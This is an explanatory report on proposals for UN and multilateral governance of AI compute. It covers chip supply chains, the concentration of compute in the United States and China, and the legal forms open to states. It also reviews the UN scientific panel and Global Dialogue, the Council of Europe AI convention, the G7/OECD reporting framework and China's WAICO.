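# Proposals for a United Nations or Multilateral Framework to Govern AI Compute and the Global AI Economy

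## Compute, the states that make it and the states that buy it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, which work together by the thousand in data centres. A few states and companies own most of it. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure it runs on. Over the past few years, UN officials, governments and researchers have proposed international schemes to limit, inspect or share compute, or to tax the profits it brings.

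Some of these schemes are multilateral. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the classic definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles that cover a whole class of actions. An arrangement open to every state, such as the UN, is universal. There are also clubs, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, whose members choose one another for shared interests or values, and bilateral deals between two states.

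Compute attracts rule-makers because governments can count chips, at least in principle. A chip is a physical object that one party makes and another buys, and it draws around 1,000 watts at full load wherever it sits. Training a model also takes data and skilled engineers, but anyone can copy data and code at almost no cost, and engineers can move.

### The supply chain

Factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest chip circuits, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them. The American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, as does Huawei in China. Most designers have no factories of their own. The American firms send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer whose plants, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group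 that tracks the inputs to AI. TSMC is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

The most expensive part of a finished AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which combines it with the processor in a single package. In late 2025 this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the world could produce. The bottleneck can therefore move from one state to another within a few years, which complicates any treaty that names a particular component.

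China has a second, much smaller supply chain. American export controls, which require firms to get permission before selling a technology abroad, restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei's Ascend chips now come from separate manufacturers. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. The gap is wider in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

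Frontier AI projects, which build models at or near the highest capability of the day, need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A leading Nvidia chip, the H100, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, so 100,000 of them would cost $3.4 billion, excluding the building and the power supply. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

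Cloud companies rent capacity in such buildings to everyone else, including some of the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Models are the last link in the chain, and many states take part only at this point, when their ministries and firms pay for access to a model that runs on chips someone else owns in another country.

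One supplier has 80% or more of the world market in each of lithography, leading-edge fabrication and AI chip design, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of 40 scientists that the General Assembly established in 2025. In memory, cloud services and paid access to models, the report puts the combined share of the three largest suppliers at over 60%. Epoch AI gives lower figures for Nvidia, at about half of all AI chips sold and just over 66% of the computing capacity in use. The estimates probably differ because they define the market differently. Google makes its own chips mainly for its own data centres, so a count of open sales would miss them.

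### How concentrated compute is

The Panel also reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Those figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses data collected up to March 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also gives 75% for the United States and 15% for China, along with 5% for the EU, but presents them as shares of all AI compute in the world, which is a stronger claim than data on 500 supercomputers can support.

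The list includes only clusters the researchers could find, and it covers a small share of the world total. It also favours big installations, while much of the world's compute is elsewhere. The 60-odd giant sites in Liang's report, including unfinished ones, equal only about 27% of the AI compute already deployed. Finally, the list records where a machine is, which doesn't establish who owns or uses it. An American company can build in Malaysia and rent the capacity to a customer in a third country. Location is the right thing to measure for a scheme that would inspect buildings, but it is close to useless for one that would tax profits, where ownership matters far more.

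In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate, this one based on customs records. The method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The estimate covers the compute each country has acquired since 2022, and for China it includes chips made domestically.

| What the figure measures | United States | China | Rest of the world | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
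| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI compute acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% (by subtraction) | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | United Nations |

The American share is still rising and reached 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the report, but about 10% by performance, because many of its chips are less powerful. By this measure, states other than the United States and China have together acquired more compute than China has. China still produced a third of the notable models of 2025, so a state's share of compute is only a rough guide to what its developers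 can do with it.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100 chips) were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's total. Smuggling sometimes shows up in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling on this scale does not threaten the American lead, but it could matter a good deal to a treaty that set China's allowance by its declared stock.

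### Producing states, importing states and states that are both

A producing state has firms that make frontier models or control the chips or equipment those models need. An importing state gets its advanced chips, cloud computing or AI models mainly from abroad. The United States and China are clearly producers, and most UN members are importers, but some states fit both definitions.

The Netherlands is the clearest case. Every leading-edge chip factory needs ASML's machines, yet Dutch firms and ministries depend largely on foreign chips, clouds and models. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia host large data centres and invest in AI abroad, but the chips in those data centres are mostly American designs made in Taiwan. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may draw attacks from adversaries who want to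 harm a rival, and Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Even the United States imports heavily. Asia supplies 65% of the world's exports of AI-related goods, and American purchases have risen sharply, according to figures from the trade insurer Allianz Trade in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

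*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records where each supplying firm has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss firms supply nine elements, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while four are located in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips. A government can offer tax breaks to firms headquartered in its country and inspect work done there. The report notes that neither link proves that the government controls anything. A foreign owner can also move a factory.

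Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness for states that import AI. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on a supplier that could restrict the service, withhold its best models or set poor terms of trade. If the state holds off to avoid this, it may fall behind economically, scientifically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues use this dilemma to argue for a joint project among middle-sized economies, and it is a little too simple. The United Nations panel notes that open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, offer a partial way out. Sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access, though it also cannot step in if somebody misuses the model. Downloaded models still need chips, so the dependence on hardware remains.

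### Three different aims

International proposals about compute pursue three aims, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The first is to limit danger. The Panel found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that advanced models could help novices with cyberattacks, fraud or the misuse of biotechnology. Proposals of this kind limit how much compute a developer may use, or require a licence above a set amount, called a compute threshold. They call for restraint from producing states, and mainly call for importing states not to shelter developers who want to escape the rule.

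A separate aim is to widen access, in response to the complaint that too few people have compute. The remedies include pooled compute (capacity that several states pay for and use together), subsidised cloud time and training for engineers. More chips in more places may also mean more sites to inspect, so this aim can conflict with the first. Attaching safeguards to access can reconcile the two, though the states seeking access may resent the conditions.

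Other proposals aim to share the economic gains from AI. A country with plenty of access to AI could still lose income because the profits go to foreign firms. The Panel warns that if AI shifts production from labour to capital, and a few firms in a few countries own that capital, states that rely on taxing wages will collect less. Cloud credits would not replace the lost revenue. These proposals use taxes, levies and funds, and could work without limiting compute.

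A 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, summarised by Natorski, found 47 proposals for international AI institutions and sorted them by function. One function was enforcing restrictions, and another was distributing benefits and access. Governments and other groups rank these goals differently. The organisers of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all member states in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is to be expected, since most governments represent importing states.

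### What each legal form can oblige a state to do

Lawyers distinguish hard law, which creates legal duties, from soft law, which creates expectations. Most international commitments on AI so far are soft.

A UN General Assembly resolution needs a majority of the votes, or two thirds on important questions. It can direct the UN's own staff and budget and set up bodies, as it did with the Panel and the Global Dialogue. For member states, it is only a recommendation, so no government has to change its laws because of it, even one that voted in favour. The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every member, but the United States and China, the two largest holders of compute, are among its five permanent members, each of which has a veto. The UN therefore cannot impose limits on either country against its will.

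Governments can also sign a **political declaration**, which is quick because no parliament has to ratify it. A government that breaks its word risks embarrassment and annoying its partners, but no legal claim. The declaration behind Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, is one example. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Non-binding commitments can still come with funding. After the group's June summit, the State Department invited bids for grants of $1 million to $50 million, starting with a scheme to track and speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

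A **framework convention** is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, but it begins with goals, regular meetings and perhaps a duty to report. Detailed obligations come in later protocols, which each state can join or refuse. The usual model is the 1992 climate convention, which was followed five years later by the Kyoto Protocol and its binding emission targets for industrialised states. A compute convention might require its parties to report their large data centres and leave any ceiling on compute to a protocol.

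Other **binding treaties** contain specific duties from the start. The parties must carry them out in good faith, and a state that never joined is not bound. Many treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice. A compute treaty would require a further step because private companies own most of the hardware. A state that promised to allow no training run above some threshold would have to pass a domestic law banning such runs, then check whether its companies were obeying it.

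An **organisation with its own staff** is usually also created by treaty. It can collect contributions, employ inspectors or run a shared computing centre, but it has only the powers its members grant it. For instance, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter nuclear sites under safeguards agreements with the states concerned. Membership may involve little more than a seat and an annual fee. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which does not require inspectors.

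## What the United Nations has set up so far

The UN works on AI governance mainly through the Panel, which assesses research on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), where governments meet once a year to discuss how to respond. Both grew out of advice from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023.

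### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, made seven recommendations. The body's members wrote as individuals and settled the text by majority consensus, so it does not represent any government or company. They complained that existing AI initiatives left out most developing countries, that standards bodies used words such as "fairness" and "safety" without agreed definitions, and that compliance often depended on goodwill.

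| Recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. |
| A policy dialogue, twice a year | The Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025. It meets once a year. |
| An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems | The 2025 resolution does not provide for one. Guterres called for common standards and testing in November 2026. |
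| A capacity development network of centres offering expertise, compute and training data | The 2025 resolution does not provide for one. It encourages UN agencies to do more with the resources they have. |
| A global fund for AI | Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. |
| A global AI data framework | The 2025 resolution does not provide for one, though it lists open data as a topic for the Dialogue. |
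| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers digital policy in general, coordinates work on AI governance. |

States acted first on two proposals that cost little and constrain nobody, and they scaled back both. The Advisory Body wanted the scientists to publish research digests every quarter, but the Assembly asked for one report a year and let the scientists decide whether to publish extra briefs. The Advisory Body also wanted governments to use the dialogue to tell one another about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies, but the Assembly's list of topics doesn't include this.

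*Governing AI for Humanity* made modest proposals on compute. None of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country, but the members thought it "unrealistic" to promise access to compute that the richest countries and companies struggled to get. They hoped to guarantee a minimum for countries that had no other way to obtain it. None of the seven recommendations would cap or inspect the compute of the countries that have the most. A separate section considered an international AI agency that could in principle do both, but the members did not include it in their recommendations.

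### From the 2024 resolutions to resolution 79/325

The Assembly had already passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of July, on international cooperation in capacity-building. Both passed without a vote, which shows that the two countries with the most compute could still accept each other's general wording at the UN. Neither resolution created an institution.

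The General Assembly then adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel describes the Compact as the first universal intergovernmental agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance. Like other Assembly texts, it does not bind states, but it committed the UN to setting up a scientific panel and a dialogue.

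Negotiators needed another eleven months to settle the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the two bodies' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that in that day's debate the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" and still expected robust capacity-building. The EU seemed most concerned with the Panel's scientific independence and a role for companies, academics and civil society in the Dialogue. The United States forced a vote on an unrelated text at the same meeting but did not request one on this resolution.

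Under the resolution, the Secretary-General proposes 40 experts for the Panel, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The President of the Assembly picks two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Both bodies may cover only non-military AI. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Panel could therefore end before its members' terms expire in February 2029.

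The resolution gives neither body a budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to find staff "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions. Those existing resources are limited. At the Panel's launch briefing on 1 July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Guterres complained that many states paid their dues late or only in part, and that the UN then had to return "unspent" money it had never received. The Assembly had agreed the day before to change that rule on a trial basis. So far Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, have supported the Panel with money or in kind.

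### How the Panel works

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. The resolution allows at most two members of any one nationality, and only China, Germany and the United States have two. China and the United States, the two largest holders of compute, therefore have a tenth of the seats between them. That share is roughly what one would expect in a universal body, and it partly explains why a producing state might be unenthusiastic about the body.

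Guterres put forward the list of Panel members as a whole, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing a possible conflict of interest. China welcomed the Panel and wanted capacity-building to be a core issue in its work.

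The American vote did not stop the Panel, which includes two scientists from the United States. The vote does mark a change from 2024, when the United States sponsored AI resolutions in the General Assembly. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the tally shows broad support among those that did but gives little indication of the others' views.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said writing the preliminary report took about a month and a half. It came out on 1 July, and a thematic brief on capacity-building followed in November. The next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue of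 May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

Members synthesise existing research and do not run experiments or collect data. Besides its figures on the concentration of compute, the United Nations report found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence on whether they work. It could not yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, including the AI supply chain. Ressa described the text as the minimum that all 40 members could accept. Its warnings are therefore probably conservative, and its omissions may reflect disagreement among members.

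The Panel makes no policy recommendations, because the Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The co-chairs have defended this restriction. At the launch, a reporter noted that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and asked what concrete commitment the Panel would push for in Geneva. Ressa answered that the Panel's task was to supply facts and leave policy to member states. Another reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, and got the same answer. Bengio added that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the members' ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought that avoiding them made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

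This is a reasonable bargain, and the members mostly kept to it. They came closest to making a proposal when they called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks among frontier developers, governments and scientists.

### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the Panel had not shown how it was protected from industry or states. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so the critique does not come from an opponent of the idea.

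The report names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and the Panel has not published its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel, and compared it with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

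The remaining criticisms concern the report's method. The Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, but the report presents a broad consensus and says only that members need not endorse every point. It warns that developers assess the safety of their own systems, but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what those systems can do. Tucker and colleagues also asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more space than the harms of systems already in use. These priorities match the research interests of some prominent members, and without an account of how the Panel chose its topics, readers cannot tell whether the match is a coincidence.

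They proposed five remedies. The Panel could adopt three by itself: publishing its method for reaching conclusions, publishing records of its deliberations, and setting out disagreements with a stated level of confidence for each position. The other two, which need help from member states and the Secretariat, are a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with full declarations and rules on when a member must step aside, and pooled funding with a firewall between the scientists and their secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates that secretariat while also pursuing policies of its own.

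Neither the Panel nor the UN appears to have replied directly. The United Nations FAQ, which predates the critique, addresses part of it. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Tucker and colleagues left open whether governments can filter the Panel's reports, and resolution 79/325 supports the Panel on this point. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, but nothing in the resolution gives them a similar right over the Panel's reports. This protects the text but makes the findings easier to dismiss, because governments find it awkward to dismiss findings after approving a summary of them, and they have approved nothing the Panel has written.

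The critics have the better case on conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose any conflicts when they are nominated and keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them. It does call for voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", but the list of four donors omits the amounts they gave, so it barely complies. These gaps would matter more if states ever used the Panel's figures to set limits or levies on compute, because a lot of money would then depend on those figures.

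### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, as well as more than 1,000 organisations from industry, academia and civil society. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

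ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) lists the programme's four themes as the opportunities and implications of AI, ways to bridge the AI divide, international cooperation on governance, and human oversight of AI systems. The resolution behind them mentions computing only once, in a clause about building capacity in high-performance computing in developing countries, so compute entered the Dialogue's agenda as something that many countries needed more of.

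The co-chairs, who are the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page they report four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it as well as gaining access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
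- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

Delegations seem unlikely to object to any of the four areas of convergence. In Geneva, Guterres had set out priorities of safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The four areas contain no red line, meaning a use or type of AI that all states would agree to forbid. The second area concerns spreading compute more widely. The summary records only what the co-chairs observed. Governments did not negotiate it line by line, and none of them has signed it.

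The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder. Some participants at a Geneva event organised with the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in technology, doubted that inclusiveness. Discussion groups there concluded that UN-style processes had created places to talk but had not shown how outside contributions affected the results.

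The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that states could add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, start work on a legal instrument, or decide that both bodies have failed and close them. Under the process the Assembly has set up, states are not due to consider a treaty before late 2027, but the Assembly could open treaty talks sooner by passing a separate resolution.

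### The Bridgetown call

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. About 150 people were due to attend in person or online, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. At the end, without waiting for the review, Guterres called on states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that states should develop the framework within a year and put independent oversight in place.

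The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures alone. Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, reviving an Advisory Body proposal that had been dropped.

Three days before the Bridgetown AI summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the proposed framework as something countries could draw on to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers had not planned for a negotiated outcome. The summit issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more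 in AI capacity in the global South, and participants raised the idea of shared regional pools of AI chips.

The framework's published outline does not include compute thresholds or ceilings. The element closest to compute is independent evaluation of advanced models, since an evaluator would first have to know which models are advanced, and training compute is one common test. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale. An importing state could write such a clause into its own contracts without a treaty if the seller agreed, but a country as small as Barbados might struggle to get that agreement.

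Guterres leaves office at the end of December, five weeks after making the call, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. A Secretary-General can convene meetings and publish drafts, but only governments can adopt a framework. Governments have shown some interest. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. The one-year deadline would fall in November 2027, around the time the review of the Compact may begin, so a new Secretary-General who wanted to pursue the proposal could raise it there.

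### What these bodies cannot do about compute

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can tax AI companies or charge their governments for the compute they hold. Member contributions fund the UN itself, and the Assembly has given the two bodies no source of income beyond staff time and gifts. They also cannot allocate compute, because they own no chips and have no budget to buy or rent any. Resolution 79/325 only encourages other parts of the UN system to help countries build capacity.

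The Panel and the Dialogue also cannot set limits. The UN says neither is a regulatory or enforcement body. If governments agreed in 2027 that very large training runs needed a ceiling, they could record that view in a "common understanding", but no state would be obliged to pass a law. The Bridgetown framework, as Gill described it, would not oblige states to do so either.

Inspection is even further off. The Panel has no right to enter a data centre or require a company to disclose how many chips it owns. Even its headline figure on American and Chinese compute came from outside researchers. If states later granted such rights, the exclusion of military AI would still be a problem, because the same chips can serve civilian and military users. A government could declare its largest data centre a military site and argue that it was outside the UN bodies' remit.

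## Regional treaties, clubs and bilateral talks

Governments have also worked on AI outside the UN. European states and some of their partners have written a treaty, the G7 has a reporting scheme for AI developers, and China and the United States each lead a group. None of these four limits how much compute a country or company may use. Pax Silica, the US-led group, comes closest to dealing with compute because its members have promised to cooperate on supplying and protecting chips.

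### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its members began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Argentina but not China. The framework convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

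The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires each party to take measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights and democratic institutions throughout their life. If a system significantly affects people's rights, they must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and to complain to an authority. Parties must also ensure that risks are assessed repeatedly, and consider whether to ban or suspend uses they think are incompatible with human rights. Many of these duties are qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate", which leave a lot to each government's discretion.

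The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which. Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

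Another exemption, which matters more for compute, covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers train a model before anyone else can use it, so even a very large training run would normally fall outside the treaty. The Council of Europe calls the convention technology-neutral, and none of its duties depends on how much compute a system took. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so parties could add a protocol on large training runs. However, the protocol would have to get around the research exemption, and a human rights treaty may not be the natural place for it.

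A Conference of the Parties will oversee the convention. There, governments will exchange information, recommend how to interpret the text and discuss amendments. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining. The Conference must agree its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect. Its listed functions do not include inspections or penalties. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints about weak enforcement and loopholes as soon as the first states had signed. The Council of Europe's secretariat will support the Conference. Parties that are not members of the Council of Europe must help pay for it, each contributing an amount agreed with the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments.

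The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

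The treaty will enter into force three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, Eunews reported at the signing. The EU counts towards the five but not the three because it is not a member, so four more ratifications are needed. Even if all four had arrived the day after the October listing, the convention could not take effect before late January 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified, so it would have no duty to carry out the convention even then. Seven years after work on it began, the convention does not yet bind anyone, though on paper it is stronger than anything the UN has adopted on AI.

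### The G7 and OECD reporting process

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, has run a reporting framework based on the code. Developers volunteer to answer questions about how they find and manage risks in their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers so that outsiders can compare them. Companies that don't take part face no penalty.

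The G7 released an updated framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of its digital ministers. Tanner and colleagues report that it takes in additional sources of data. Efforts are also under way to get more organisations to use the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. Governments can't add up incidents that they define differently. Participants in a July 2026 session of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of off-the-record policy discussions, warned that diverging methods could make reports from different jurisdictions hard to compare. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions for this reason.

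A month after the update, G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt joined the discussions as guests. The leaders had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to lunch, and their talks on AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Their most specific commitments were about protecting children online. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its members decide by consensus. Each year's host has a large say in the agenda, which may be why the declarations in France left out a process that began in Japan.

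A company that reports under the G7 framework accepts no limit on its compute, and no inspector checks its answers against what is in its data centres. The framework's main value for a future compute agreement is probably that it gets companies used to reporting in a common format. The United States is a G7 member and most of its leading developers are used to dealing with the group, but China and its developers are outside it.

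### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended the ceremony. Brazil is also a founder, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

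Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first of them to approve the agreement, through the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress, and that preparations for full operation are still under way.

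The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. Its stated principles are "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The announcement does not give a voting rule, budget or scale of contributions, although these will determine how much control the other members have. If China pays for most of the work and hosts the staff, it will probably have strong influence whatever the voting rule. If each member has an equal vote, though, the others could still block decisions they dislike.

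WAICO's announced priorities are practical partnerships and helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities. They do not include a ceiling on compute or the inspection of data centres. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, China's planning agency released a separate action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including "intelligent computing". The plan may lead to shared data centres or cheap computing time for some members, but WAICO does not so far require its members to provide either.

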